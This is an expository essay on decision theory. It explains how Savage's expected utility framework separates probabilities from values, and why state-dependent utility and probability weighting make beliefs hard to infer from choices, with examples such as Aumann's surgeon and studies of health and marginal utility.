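# State-dependent utility, probability weighting and the limits of separating probabilities from values

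## What does it mean to separate probabilities from values?

In decision theory, a choice under uncertainty depends on how likely each possibility is and how much the person choosing values what would happen in it. Advice often separates the two, with a meteorologist, doctor or computer model estimating the chances and the client deciding what is worth having or avoiding. Two features of people's preferences complicate this separation. One is state-dependent utility, which means that the same outcome, say $100, is worth more to a person in some circumstances than in others. The other is probability weighting, which means that a person acts on a 5% chance as if it were, for instance, a 10% chance.

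The complications from state-dependent utility and probability weighting are easiest to see by comparison with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, in which probabilities and values are separate numbers.

### The expected utility formula

Much of the vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. His *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) defined a state of the world as a description that leaves out nothing relevant to the decision. An outcome is anything that may happen to the person, and an act assigns an outcome to each state. In Savage's example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. Breaking the sixth egg into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and no omelet if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first gives a six-egg omelet if it is good and a five-egg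 omelet if it is rotten, with a saucer to wash in either state.

A decision about insurance has the same structure. Suppose a household could lose $1,000, and a policy that covers the whole loss costs $200.

| | The loss occurs | The loss does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the policy | −$200 | −$200 |
| Do not buy | −$1,000 | $0 |

Utility is a number for how much the person values an outcome. Write p(s) for the probability of state s, f(s) for the outcome of act f in that state, and u for utility. The expected utility of the act is then

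EU(f) = p(s₁) · u(f(s₁)) + p(s₂) · u(f(s₂)) + … + p(sₙ) · u(f(sₙ)),

and the theory recommends the act with the highest total.

For a client whose utility is linear in money, losing $1,000 is five times as bad as paying a $200 premium to insure against that loss. Buying the policy has an expected utility of −200, and not buying has an expected utility of −1,000 times the chance of the loss. The two are equal at a chance of 20%, and above that the client should buy. A second client dreads the loss because it would mean missing the rent. For this client the premium still has a utility of −200, but the loss has a utility of −2,000, so the break-even chance is 10%. If the true chance is 15%, the first client should go without insurance and the second should buy it, even though they agree about the odds.

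The idea that a sum's utility can differ from its monetary value is much older than Savage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* cites Daniel Bernoulli, who observed in 1738 that a rich man might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000, while a pauper would be foolish to.

A client also has to supply more than a ranking of outcomes. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the chance of rain is 60% and a walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella. The walker would most like to be dry without an umbrella, then dry with one, then wet. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 4. With utilities of 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The advice depends on the relative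 sizes of the gaps between outcomes. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, and Savage proved that any two utility functions for the same person differ only in their zero point and unit.

### The forecaster and the client

In the formula, p and u are separate terms, so different people can supply them. Richard Rudner and others had argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgements, because accepting a hypothesis means deciding that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey drew on the separation of p and u to reply that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. Suppose that tests on samples make it equally probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus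 and that a batch of roller-skate ball bearings is sound. A buyer might reasonably use the bearings and throw out the vaccine. Even for the vaccine alone, how bad a mistake would be depends on whether it is meant for children or for pet monkeys. Nobody can say how much confidence is enough without knowing how a result will be used, and the scientist publishing it usually does not know. Jeffrey presented his view as a consequence of Rudner's argument, and did not think it fully satisfactory.

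The arrangement works only if the client can rely on the forecaster's probabilities, and the usual minimum requirement is calibration. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) defines a forecaster as well calibrated if, in the long run, events given a probability of 30% happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

Calibrated forecasts are useful even to clients whose values the forecaster doesn't know. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, studied a forecaster who issues a probability each day for an event such as rain, and a client who chooses whatever act maximises expected utility on that forecast. They measured the client's regret, which is how much utility the client loses compared with following a forecaster who announces the overall frequency of rain every day. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the average regret per day shrinks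 towards zero, whatever the client's utilities.

A client who relies on the forecast chooses the same act on every day when it is 15%. If the event happens on 15% of those days, the client's average utility equals the expected utility the client calculated, and no other single act would have done better over those days. The same holds for the 30% days and for every other forecast value. A forecaster who aims only at a good score on one standard measure, such as the squared gap between forecast and result, cannot guarantee this to every client. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that clients don't need full calibration. They defined a weaker property, U-calibration, that is necessary and sufficient for low regret across all clients, and gave a forecasting method under which total regret grows only with the square root of the number of forecasts.

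This supports the division of labour, but the benchmark is low, because the dull forecaster is perfectly calibrated too. If 15% of the houses in a town flood, an insurer's model that assigns every house a 15% chance is calibrated but of no use to the family at the top of the hill. A good forecaster must also distinguish the houses that are more likely to flood from those that are less likely to. The guarantee also applies only to clients who maximise expected utility.

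### Reading beliefs from bets

So far the probabilities have come from outside. A second tradition tries to infer what a person already believes from what they choose. *Do bets reveal beliefs* (Baccelli 2015) calls this the betting approach and traces it to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Savage. Savage distrusted asking people how likely they think something is, partly because their answer may have no connection with what they do when something is at stake. He used a small wager instead. Someone is about to break two eggs, one brown and one white. We offer them a dollar if the egg they pick turns out to be good, and we replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens. If they pick the brown egg, they think it more likely to be good.

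It is hard to infer a numerical probability from a bet, because the person's choice also depends on how they value the prizes. Suppose someone is indifferent between $250 for certain and a ticket that pays $1,000 if it rains tomorrow. If their utility is linear in money, they think the chance of rain is 25%. If their utility is the square root of the amount, then $250 is worth half as much to them as $1,000, and they think the chance is 50%. Baccelli notes that de Finetti's method works for people whose utility is linear in money. A common remedy is to keep the stakes small. Jeffrey compared betting odds to the height of a column of mercury, which reliably indicates temperature only within a certain range.

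Ramsey and Savage wanted a method that would work for any utility function. In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", Ramsey started from an event that the person regards as an even chance and does not care about for its own sake. He could use this event to measure the person's utilities, and then use those utilities to measure the person's other beliefs. In *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, Bradley reads the essay as solving the problem of measuring partial belief.

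Savage instead started with beliefs, holding the prize fixed. If a person would rather have $1,000 riding on rain than on some other event, they consider rain more likely, whatever the shape of their utility for money. We can get a number by comparing rain with events whose probabilities are clear to the person, such as the tosses of a coin they firmly believe is fair. Ten tosses have 1,024 equally likely sequences. If the person is indifferent between a prize for rain and the same prize for any one of 307 chosen sequences, their probability of rain is about 30%.

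The same method can measure utilities. The best outcome is given a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of an outcome in between is the chance of the best outcome in a gamble between the two that the person finds exactly as good. The client who dreads missing the rent is indifferent between losing $200 for certain and a 10% risk of losing $1,000, so losing $200 has a utility of 0.9. For the client with linear utility, the break-even risk is 20% and the utility is 0.8.

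Savage's theorem gives conditions under which all this is possible. The person's preferences among acts must satisfy a list of postulates. One is that the preferences form a consistent order, without cycles. Another comes from what Savage called the sure-thing principle. He illustrated it with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would, and so should buy it without waiting for the result. Two more postulates concern inferring beliefs from bets. Learning which state has occurred must not change the person's ranking of outcomes, and which event they would rather bet on must not depend on the size of the prize.

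If a person's preferences satisfy the whole list, the person chooses as if maximising expected utility. In Savage's framework, exactly one set of probabilities fits those preferences, and the utilities are also unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) describes this as the promise of the whole tradition, that a person's beliefs can be inferred from enough of their choices. The inference depends on assuming that a given outcome is worth the same in every state, which the choices cannot confirm.

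The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out that a person could satisfy every postulate and still have actual beliefs and desires quite unlike the ones the theorem derives from their choices. The notes suggest that the best explanation of such orderly preferences is usually that the person does hold those beliefs and desires. That seems right for ordinary cases, but it is an inference and not part of the proof. Savage cared less about inferring what other people believe and want, and his main use for the postulates was "to police my own decisions for consistency".

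### Inferring and advising

The betting approach and the forecaster's service use the same formula for different tasks. The betting approach uses it to infer a person's beliefs and values from their choices, while the forecaster's service uses it to advise a client by combining probabilities from a good outside source with the client's values.

In a case from Baccelli, a political expert believes that a certain candidate will win a national election. She also thinks his victory would be such a disaster that no amount of money would matter to her afterwards. Money is worth something to her only if he loses, so she bets that he will lose. An observer who uses her bets to learn the likely result will wrongly conclude that she expects him to lose.

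Now suppose a friend wants to advise her on whether to take such a bet, at stakes of $100 either way, and has reliable polling that puts the candidate's chance at 80%. The friend can easily work out the answer. She won't mind losing $100 if the candidate wins, and she will value the $100 she gains if he loses, so she should take the bet. The friend calculates expected utility as usual, but with a utility for each pair of outcome and state instead of one for each outcome. The model of Kleinberg and colleagues already has this form, because the client's utility there depends both on the act and on whether the event happens, so their guarantee still holds when utility is state-dependent.

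So state-dependence is mainly a problem for inference. It can still affect an adviser who has learned the client's values from past choices and had to guess at the beliefs behind them. Suppose Ann and Bob will each pay at most $200 to insure against the $1,000 loss. Ann has linear utility and thinks the chance of the loss is 20%. Bob dreads missing the rent and thinks the chance is 10%. An adviser who sees only their purchases cannot tell them apart. If a calibrated forecast then puts the chance at 15% for both, Ann should drop her policy and Bob should keep his. Further questions of Savage's kind would distinguish Ann from Bob, since each has a single utility for each outcome. State-dependence is harder to deal with because even a complete record of someone's choices may not determine their beliefs and values.

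Probability weighting complicates both tasks. Carol also pays exactly $200. Her utility is linear, like Ann's, and she thinks the chance of the loss is 10%, like Bob, but she makes decisions as if it were 20%. For anyone trying to infer beliefs, her weighting is a third possible explanation of the same purchase. If Carol is then told that the chance is 15%, she will give the loss a weight of more than 20%, since she already gave 20% to a smaller chance, and she will want to keep the policy. But her utilities and the forecast give the loss an expected cost of only $150, which is a reason to drop the policy. To make a recommendation, the adviser now needs to know Carol's decision weights as well as the probability and her utilities, and has to decide whether the recommendation should use those weights. If it does, and the forecast is right, Carol will pay on average $50 a year more for insurance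 than she would have lost without it.

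## Why can the same choices fit different probabilities?

Ann and Bob pay the same $200 to insure against a $1,000 loss, but further questions of Savage's kind would show that their reasons differ. Another customer, Dana, will also pay at most $200. Like Bob, she thinks the chance of the loss is 10%, but a dollar is worth 2.25 times as much to her if the loss occurs as if it doesn't. If an adviser asked Ann and Dana to rank every possible policy and every possible bet on the loss, their rankings would be identical, so the adviser could not learn from the rankings that Ann thinks the loss is twice as likely as Dana does.

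### The rescaling argument

Ann's utility is 1 unit per dollar in both states. We can write Dana's as 2 units per dollar if the loss occurs and 8/9 of a unit if it does not, since 2 is 2.25 times 8/9.

| | Ann | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the loss | 20% | 10% |
| Utility of a dollar if the loss occurs | 1 | 2 |
| Utility of a dollar if it does not | 1 | 8/9 |
| Expected utility of buying | 0.2 × (−200) + 0.8 × (−200) = −200 | 0.1 × (−400) + 0.9 × (−177.8) = −200 |
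| Expected utility of not buying | 0.2 × (−1,000) + 0.8 × 0 = −200 | 0.1 × (−2,000) + 0.9 × 0 = −200 |

Ann and Dana assign the same expected utility to any act, not just these two. If an act brings x dollars when the loss occurs and y dollars when it does not, its expected utility for Ann is 0.2x + 0.8y. For Dana it is 0.1 × 2x + 0.9 × (8/9)y, which is also 0.2x + 0.8y.

We can construct someone like Dana for any probabilities we like. Baccelli gives the general argument, which takes three steps. It starts from a person with probabilities p and a single utility function u, for whom each state s adds p(s) · u(f(s)) to the expected utility of an act f. Now choose any other probabilities q that are above zero in every state and add up to 1. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(s) leaves it unchanged:

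p(s) · u(f(s)) = q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)] · u(f(s)).

Finally, treat the last two factors together as a new utility function, v, which depends on the state as well as the outcome: vₛ(x) = [p(s)/q(s)] · u(x). The total is then

EU(f) = q(s₁) · vₛ₁(f(s₁)) + … + q(sₙ) · vₛₙ(f(sₙ)).

Every act keeps its expected utility, so a person with beliefs q and utilities v ranks all acts the same way as a person with beliefs p and utilities u. For Ann and Dana, the two multipliers are 0.2/0.1 = 2 and 0.8/0.9 = 8/9.

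Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, points out that we could assign the same beliefs to everyone who satisfies Savage's postulates, say an equal chance for every state, and attribute all the differences in their behaviour to their utilities. Even a probability of zero can be reinterpreted. If someone's choices never depend on what an act brings in a particular state, they may think the state impossible, or they may think it quite likely but be indifferent to what happens to them in it.

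A complete record of choices fixes the product of probability and utility for each state and outcome, apart from arbitrary units and zero points. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, call this product an evaluation function rather than a utility function because it already includes the person's probabilities. The product is enough to predict which act the person will choose.

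We can also learn more about utility than about probability from choices. Rescaling multiplies all the utilities within a state by the same positive number, so it doesn't change the ranking of outcomes in that state, the relative sizes of the gaps between their utilities, or the person's attitude to risk. We can tell from Ann's and Dana's choices that both are risk-neutral in both states, but not how much a dollar in one state is worth compared with a dollar in the other.

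Ramsey's method has the same problem. It tests whether a person gives an event an even chance by checking whether they are indifferent between two bets, one that pays $100 if the event happens and $10 if it doesn't, and one that pays $10 if it happens and $100 if it doesn't. As Baccelli shows, someone who gives the event a probability of 1/3 is also indifferent if money is worth twice as much to them when the event happens. Ramsey also required that the person not care whether the event itself happens, but we must still assume that money is worth the same to them either way to conclude that the probability is 1/2.

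These differences don't matter for predicting Ann's and Dana's next choice among the same acts, but they do matter once someone gives them better information. Suppose they both accept a forecast that puts the chance of the loss at 15%. Ann should drop her policy, as before. Dana should keep hers, because her expected utility is now 0.15 × (−400) + 0.85 × (−177.8), or about −211, with the policy and 0.15 × (−2,000) = −300 without it. An adviser who had studied their past choices and assumed that a dollar is always worth the same would wrongly tell Dana to drop her policy too.

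### The man whose wife faces an operation

Savage learned of the problem from a now famous example that the game theorist Robert Aumann sent him in a 1971 letter. The letter appeared in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, in a book of essays edited by the economist Jacques Drèze.

In Baccelli's version, Mr Smith's wife is gravely ill and needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure. His wife wants to know what he thinks her chances are, and she may use his opinion to decide whether to go ahead. She asks a decision theorist to find out by Savage's method, so the theorist lets Mr Smith bet money on the operation's success or failure.

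However, money may be worth a different amount to Mr Smith, perhaps less, if his wife dies. Baccelli considers four ways he might react to her death. In all of them, Mr Smith maximises expected utility and has definite beliefs, and if his wife lives, his utility for a prize of x dollars is x, for prizes from $0 to $100.

| Mr Smith's reaction | Utility of $x if she dies | His probability that she dies | What Savage's method finds |
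|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | No consistent answer, because his bets change with the prize |
| Ascetic | −x | 1/3 | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| Devastated | The same for every x | 1/2 | 0 |
| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

If the cautious husband lost his wife's support, he would give up his ambitious projects and become averse to risk, so the utility of $x to him would be √x rather than x. Suppose he can bet either that the operation will fail, which he thinks has a probability of 50%, or that it will succeed and his wife will be home within a week, which he thinks has a probability of only 10%. If the prize is $100, the bet on her early return has an expected utility of 0.1 × 100 = 10 and the bet on failure has 0.5 × √100 = 5, so he bets on her return. If the prize is $9, the expected utilities are 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and 0.5 × √9 = 1.5, so he bets on failure.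 A theorist who assumed that he always bets on the event he thinks more likely would conclude from the $100 choice that he thinks the 10% event is more likely than the 50% one.

The cautious husband breaks only Savage's fourth postulate, the rule that the size of the prize must not affect which event a person would rather bet on.

As Baccelli observes, the fourth postulate implies that Mr Smith's attitude to risk is the same whether his wife lives or dies, and rationality does not require that. Savage's method of measuring probabilities works only if the postulate holds. The method allows any utility curve for money, but the curve must have the same shape in every state.

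If his wife dies, the ascetic husband would give up worldly concerns and devote himself to prayer, so he would rather have nothing than $1. The dollar has a value of 1 to him if she survives and −1 if she dies. He thinks she has a 2/3 chance of surviving, so overall he prefers $1 for certain to nothing, since 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3. These preferences violate Savage's third postulate, which says that a person who prefers one outcome to another must still prefer it when the choice affects only what happens in a particular event, unless the event is "null", meaning that the person never cares what an act brings in that event. Baccelli compares the postulate to a rule that every member of a society must prefer whatever the society prefers.

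A $1 bet on his wife's death has an expected utility of −1/3 for the ascetic husband, while a $1 bet on an impossible event has an expected utility of 0. Savage's method therefore implies that he thinks her death is less likely than an impossible event. Which event he prefers to bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize, so he satisfies the fourth postulate. Baccelli uses this example to argue that a person can satisfy the fourth postulate without the third, so theorists are mistaken when they describe the third as a weak form of state-independence and the fourth as a stronger form, as they often do.

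The cautious and ascetic husbands violate Savage's postulates, so a theorist who checks the postulates won't assign them a probability. The devastated and downhearted husbands satisfy every postulate, so checking them would not reveal a problem.

Suppose a husband believes his wife has an even chance of survival, but nothing would matter to him if she died. He doesn't care what any act would bring him in that event, so the event is null, and Savage's theorem assigns it a probability of zero. Karni and Schmeidler noted that a person may be indifferent in this way either because they give the state no chance or because all the prizes would be equally good to them if it occurred. Savage's framework can't distinguish these explanations because both lead to the same choices.

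If his wife died, the downhearted husband would carry on, but he would enjoy everything half as much. He too believes the odds are even. A $100 bet on her survival has an expected utility of 1/2 × 100 = 50 for him, and a $100 bet on her death has 1/2 × 50 = 25. Since he acts as if survival were twice as likely as death, the method gives probabilities of 2/3 for survival and 1/3 for death. If his wife relies on the result, she will think he is much more hopeful than he is.

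Comparing his bets with bets on a fair die would give his wife's death the same mistaken probability, 1/3. He finds a $100 bet on her death exactly as good as a $100 bet on the die showing one or two, which has a probability of 1/3. The die could pay out whether she lives or dies, so $100 won on it is worth 75 to him on average, and a one-in-three chance of winning it is worth 25, the same as the bet on her death.

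### Dollars and yen

The example of the four husbands involves grief, but the same problem can arise without strong feelings. In *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld gave an example that involves only exchange rates.

Suppose there are three possible states, in which a dollar will be worth 100, 125 and 150 yen. A trader whose utility for dollars is linear doesn't care which state a $1 prize depends on. If a dollar is worth the same to her in all three states, she gives each a probability of 1/3.

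If she bets in yen instead, she is no longer indifferent, because a given yen prize converts into more dollars in the first state than in the others.

| | $1 = 100 yen | $1 = 125 yen | $1 = 150 yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability inferred from dollar bets | 0.3333 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 |
| Dollar value of a 1,000-yen prize | $10.00 | $8.00 | $6.67 |
| Probability inferred from yen bets | 0.4054 | 0.3243 | 0.2703 |

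Each number in the last row is a dollar value divided by the total, $24.67. Someone who saw only her bets in yen, and assumed that a yen is worth the same to her in every state, would conclude that she thinks the first state is the most likely.

Her preferences are consistent and stay the same whether prizes are counted in dollars or yen. They also satisfy Savage's third and fourth postulates in either currency. She prefers more yen to fewer in every state, just as she prefers more dollars, and she would rather win any given yen prize in the first state than in the second. Savage's theorem therefore applies in each currency. When the outcomes are amounts of dollars, exactly one set of probabilities fits her preferences with each outcome having the same utility in every state, and it is 1/3 for each state. When the outcomes are amounts of yen, the only such set is 0.4054, 0.3243 and 0.2703.

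The rescaling argument applies here too. If a dollar is always worth the same to her, the value of a yen varies across states, and if a yen is always worth the same, a dollar must be worth one and a half times as much in the third state as in the first. The postulates are compatible with both accounts because they concern only how she ranks acts, and both accounts rank every act the same way. If we knew that she lived in Ohio and bought nothing from Japan, we would have good reason to trust the dollar figures, but we could not learn this from her preferences among these bets. Even then, prices in Ohio may move with the exchange rate, and if they do, neither set of figures is right.

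### What choices can and cannot test

State-independent preferences are easy to confuse with state-independent utility. Preferences are state-independent if they satisfy conditions such as Savage's third and fourth postulates. Choices can test these conditions, and the cautious and ascetic husbands fail them. Utility is state-independent if an outcome is worth the same to the person in every state. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, stresses that the claim about utility is stronger. If someone's preferences are state-independent, they can be described with one utility function for all states, but that description need not be the correct one, since the rescaling argument supplies infinitely many others.

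Tsakas illustrates the gap with a modern example similar to Aumann's. A man is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological disease, and may recover within a year. His wife's utility is linear in money whether or not he recovers, but the value of a dollar to her may differ between the two cases. She is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. With the policy, she would gain $90,000 if he stays paralysed and lose $10,000 if he recovers. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovering. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can enjoy it together. If a dollar is then worth three times as much to her, the same indifference means she gives him a 75% chance. If it is worth nine times as much, she gives him a 50% chance.

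Further questions about insurance will not decide between these answers, because choices cannot reveal that utilities vary from state to state when they differ only in scale, as the downhearted husband's do. Choices can reveal a difference in shape. If the wife would seek out risks with her husband healthy but was neutral towards risk with him paralysed, no single utility function would fit her choices, and we would know that her utility varied.

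Baccelli quotes the economist Edi Karni, who wrote that the uniqueness of Savage's probabilities rests on "the convention that the utility function be state-independent". This seems right as a description of the theorem, but some conventions are more plausible than others. We could reinterpret Ann as thinking that the chance of the loss is only 1%, but a dollar would then have to be worth nearly 25 times as much to her if the loss occurred. Her choices are consistent with that, but anyone who knew how she lived would dismiss it. For a $1 bet on whether an egg is rotten, we can reasonably assume that the dollar is worth the same either way. That assumption is much harder to defend when the event is a spouse's death, and an observer who has only the bets cannot tell which kind of case it is.

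### Savage's replies

Savage had published one reply in *The Foundations of Statistics* long before Aumann wrote to him. He described a person who must choose between buying a bathing suit and a tennis racket for a picnic, and who would want the bathing suit only if the picnic were near water. The value of a bathing suit therefore seems to depend on the state. Savage answered that outcomes in his sense are experiences, rather than owning a bathing suit. Having a swim with friends is one such experience, and sitting on a hot beach with a new racket while the friends swim is another. Each can have a single value.

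For Mr Smith, this means replacing "$50" with two outcomes, "$50 and his wife has recovered" and "$50 and his wife has died". He can value them as differently as he likes. The cautious and ascetic husbands no longer violate the third and fourth postulates, because no outcome changes its value from one state to another.

The new outcomes seem to describe accurately what Mr Smith cares about, and an adviser who already has the probabilities can use them. But Savage's method for finding the probabilities relies on constant acts, which bring the same outcome in every state. His third postulate uses these acts to determine which outcome a person prefers, and his fourth uses bets in which the same prize can depend on any event. With the new outcomes, one constant act gives Mr Smith $50 and a wife who has recovered, even if the operation kills her. Baccelli objects that redescription generates infinitely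 many such impossible acts. No one could offer them to Mr Smith, and it is not clear what it would mean for him to prefer one to another.

Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, treat constant acts as a problem for Savage's system in general and propose solving it with utilities that vary with context. In *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, Burkhard Schipper considers three ways of handling incoherent acts and finds that each limits what choice experiments can reveal about beliefs.

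Leaving out the impossible acts does not solve the problem either. Even when each outcome includes whether the downhearted husband's wife lives, the same choices fit different probabilities. "$50 and his wife has died" can occur only if the operation fails. We may give this outcome a utility of 25 and failure a probability of 1/2, or give the outcome a utility of 37.5 and failure a probability of 1/3. Either way, it contributes 12.5 to the expected utility of any act that includes it. If we also multiply his utilities when she lives by 3/4 and raise the probability of success from 1/2 to 2/3, every act he could choose keeps the same expected utility.

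Baccelli's second objection is that redescription explains away too much. Savage presented his third and fourth postulates as conditions that a person's preferences might fail to meet. If every apparent failure means that someone has described the outcomes badly, state-dependent utility cannot exist, yet economists who study health insurance use the idea routinely and without difficulty.

Redescription does work when the missing detail could be present in any state. In another of Tsakas's examples, if the husband recovers, his wife receives a side payment that the observer doesn't know about. Her utility for money seems to vary with his health only because the observer is recording her winnings instead of her total wealth. Any level of total wealth could occur whether or not he recovers, so total wealth can serve as an outcome in Savage's sense. Redescription fails for Mr Smith because the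 missing detail is the state itself.

Savage acknowledged in his answer to Aumann that the problem was serious, but he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along" (quoted by Tsakas). Economists have since proposed several methods that use evidence beyond ordinary choices among acts, and Baccelli argues that the problem is less severe for people who do not maximise expected utility. Tsakas, however, regards the problem as still open.

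This ambiguity mattered less in Savage's day than it does now. According to Tsakas, early decision theorists mainly wanted to predict choices and to show that subjective probability has a sound definition, and the description with a single utility function served both purposes. When applied economists later became interested in what people actually believe, they treated the probabilities in that description as the correct ones. Almost all current methods of eliciting beliefs measure those probabilities, so for the downhearted husband they would give a one-in-three chance that his wife will die.

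## When does the value of money depend on what happens?

Anyone who buys health insurance has to decide how much money to have if they fall ill, while far fewer people bet on whether a spouse will survive an operation. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, gives health insurance, which the economist Kenneth Arrow analysed in the early 1970s, as a known example of state-dependent utility. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives legal judgments, medical decisions and property investment as examples. A property expert who owns several houses is richer when house prices rise, so a $100 prize may be worth less to her then.

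To decide how much insurance to buy against illness, a client needs to know the marginal utility of money in each state, which is how much utility one more dollar would add. Knowing how bad illness is isn't enough, because someone could be miserable when ill and still get as much utility from an extra dollar as when healthy.

### Insurance and irreplaceable goods

Suppose the chance of illness is 25% and insurance is actuarially fair, meaning that the premium equals the average payout. A dollar of cover then costs 25 cents, leaving the client 75 cents better off if they fall ill and 25 cents worse off if they stay healthy. Weighted by probability, the gain and the loss are equal (0.25 × 0.75 = 0.75 × 0.25), so extra cover is worth buying whenever a dollar adds more utility in illness than in health. The client should keep buying until the marginal utility of money is the same in both states.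 If utility doesn't depend on health, that means having equal wealth in both, but if illness makes money less useful, the client should choose to be poorer when ill.

Arrow's 1974 paper on "generalized deductibles" showed that when insurers charge more than the fair price, the best policy pays out only in states where marginal utility would otherwise be above some threshold, and pays just enough to bring it down to that threshold. If utility doesn't depend on the state, this is an ordinary policy with one deductible, the part of any loss that the client bears, but if it does, the deductible should vary from one illness to another.

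In 1977 the economists Philip Cook and Daniel Graham applied similar reasoning to goods that money cannot replace, such as a family heirloom or a person's health. For example, a woman might have $100,000 and a family portrait with no resale value. Her utility is the natural logarithm of her wealth, minus 0.1 if she loses the portrait. If it were stolen, she would pay the thief up to about $9,500 to get it back, because paying that much would also lower her utility by about 0.1. Yet she should not insure it, even at a fair price. Losing the portrait changes neither her wealth nor what an extra dollar is worth to her, so she has no reason to give up money now to have more if she loses it.

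With $200,000 she would pay the thief about $19,000. Cook and Graham showed that when richer people would pay more to recover a good, as here, the best fairly priced insurance still leaves the owner worse off after the loss than before it. An observer should not conclude from her lack of insurance that she thinks the portrait is safe or that she doesn't care about it.

### What illness does to the value of a dollar

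Illness could raise or lower the value of money. De Donder, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) explain in *Income Gradients in Health-State Dependence* that illness may make travel and sports equipment less valuable, and home modifications and paid care more valuable.

Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo (2013), in *What Good Is Wealth Without Health?*, studied this question using the Health and Retirement Study, a survey that follows older Americans over time. They measured utility by whether people said they had been happy for most of the past week, and used long-run income as a stand-in for spending. They compared how happiness changed among richer and poorer people as they developed chronic diseases. An equal drop in happiness for both groups would mean that money adds as much to happiness in illness as in health, while a larger drop among richer people would mean that it adds less.

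They found that the happiness advantage of rich people over poor people shrank as health worsened. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of chronic diseases was associated with a fall of 10% to 25% in marginal utility, relative to its level with no chronic disease. This estimate depends on treating happiness reports as a measure of utility with equal steps, so that a fall from 90% to 80% in the share of rich people who say they are happy represents the same loss as a fall from 70% to 60% among the poor.

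Ameriks, Briggs and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Term-Care Utility and Late-in-Life Saving*, instead asked 1,241 single clients of the investment company Vanguard, all aged 55 or over, to make a hypothetical choice. They imagined being 80, living alone, and having a 25% chance of needing help throughout the next year with activities such as bathing, dressing and eating. They divided $100,000 between two plans. Each dollar in the care plan paid $4 if they needed help, and each dollar in the other plan paid $1 if they did not. Insurance would cover doctors and hospitals, but they would have to pay for any long-term care themselves, and they could not save or bequeath any of the money.

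Most people put between $30,000 and $50,000 into the care plan, which gave them $120,000 to $200,000 if they needed care and $50,000 to $70,000 if they did not. Some gap is expected because the care plan paid back a dollar per dollar on average, and the other plan only 75 cents. But a person whose utility was the logarithm of wealth in both states would have put in just $25,000, which would give them $100,000 if they needed care and $75,000 if they did not. Logarithmic utility can explain a choice of $160,000 and $60,000 only if a dollar is worth twice as much, at any given level of wealth, when the person needs care.

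Ameriks and colleagues' question states the probability, which is an advantage over data on real insurance purchases. If respondents accept the 25% and don't weight it, their answers depend only on their utilities. But a respondent with state-independent logarithmic utility who gave the 25% chance a decision weight of 40% would also choose $160,000 and $60,000.

Ameriks and colleagues then fitted a utility function to these answers, answers to other hypothetical choices, and the respondents' actual wealth. In the fitted function, the first $37,000 or so of yearly spending in the care state meets only basic needs. An extra dollar is worth the same to a person spending about $127,000 a year in the care state as to one spending $60,000 in good health. When they used the survey answers alone, the basic need rose to about $64,000, but the utility of spending beyond it was lower. On those estimates,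 an extra dollar is worth more in the care state than in good health only up to about $147,000 of yearly spending. The evidence for a large fixed need is therefore stronger than the evidence that every dollar is worth more to someone in care.

That fixed need largely explains why the two studies have opposite results. Someone with arthritis or high blood pressure may enjoy restaurants and holidays less but have little new to spend money on, apart from treatment. Someone who can't wash or dress alone needs paid help, and in the figures Ameriks and colleagues used, a year in a private nursing-home room cost $92,000 on average. Both results could be right if marginal utility falls as chronic diseases accumulate but rises once a person loses their independence. The methods also differ, since one study relies on how happy people say they are and the other on what people expect to want in a state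 most of them have never been in.

Later work mostly fits this explanation. Kools and Knoef (2019), in *Health and the Marginal Utility of Consumption*, estimated how much extra income Europeans need to stay equally satisfied with their finances after their health gets worse. They found that marginal utility was about 28% higher for people with limitations in daily activities, and that medical spending did not explain the increase. Achou and colleagues (2026), in *At Home versus in a Nursing Home*, found that among people who need care, money is worth significantly more to those who receive it at home. "Needing care" may therefore be too broad a state for advice about how much to save.

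Leive and Sun (2025), in *Fit to consume*, used a monthly survey of older people's health and spending in Singapore from 2015 to 2019. When a person's health fell by one standard deviation, on an index based on chronic conditions, their spending excluding durable goods fell by 10%. People with more in their medical savings accounts cut their spending by similar amounts, which is evidence against the explanation that illness had left people short of money. Leive and Sun estimated that marginal utility is 3.5% higher for each standard deviation of better health. Finkelstein and colleagues found a much larger effect in the same direction.

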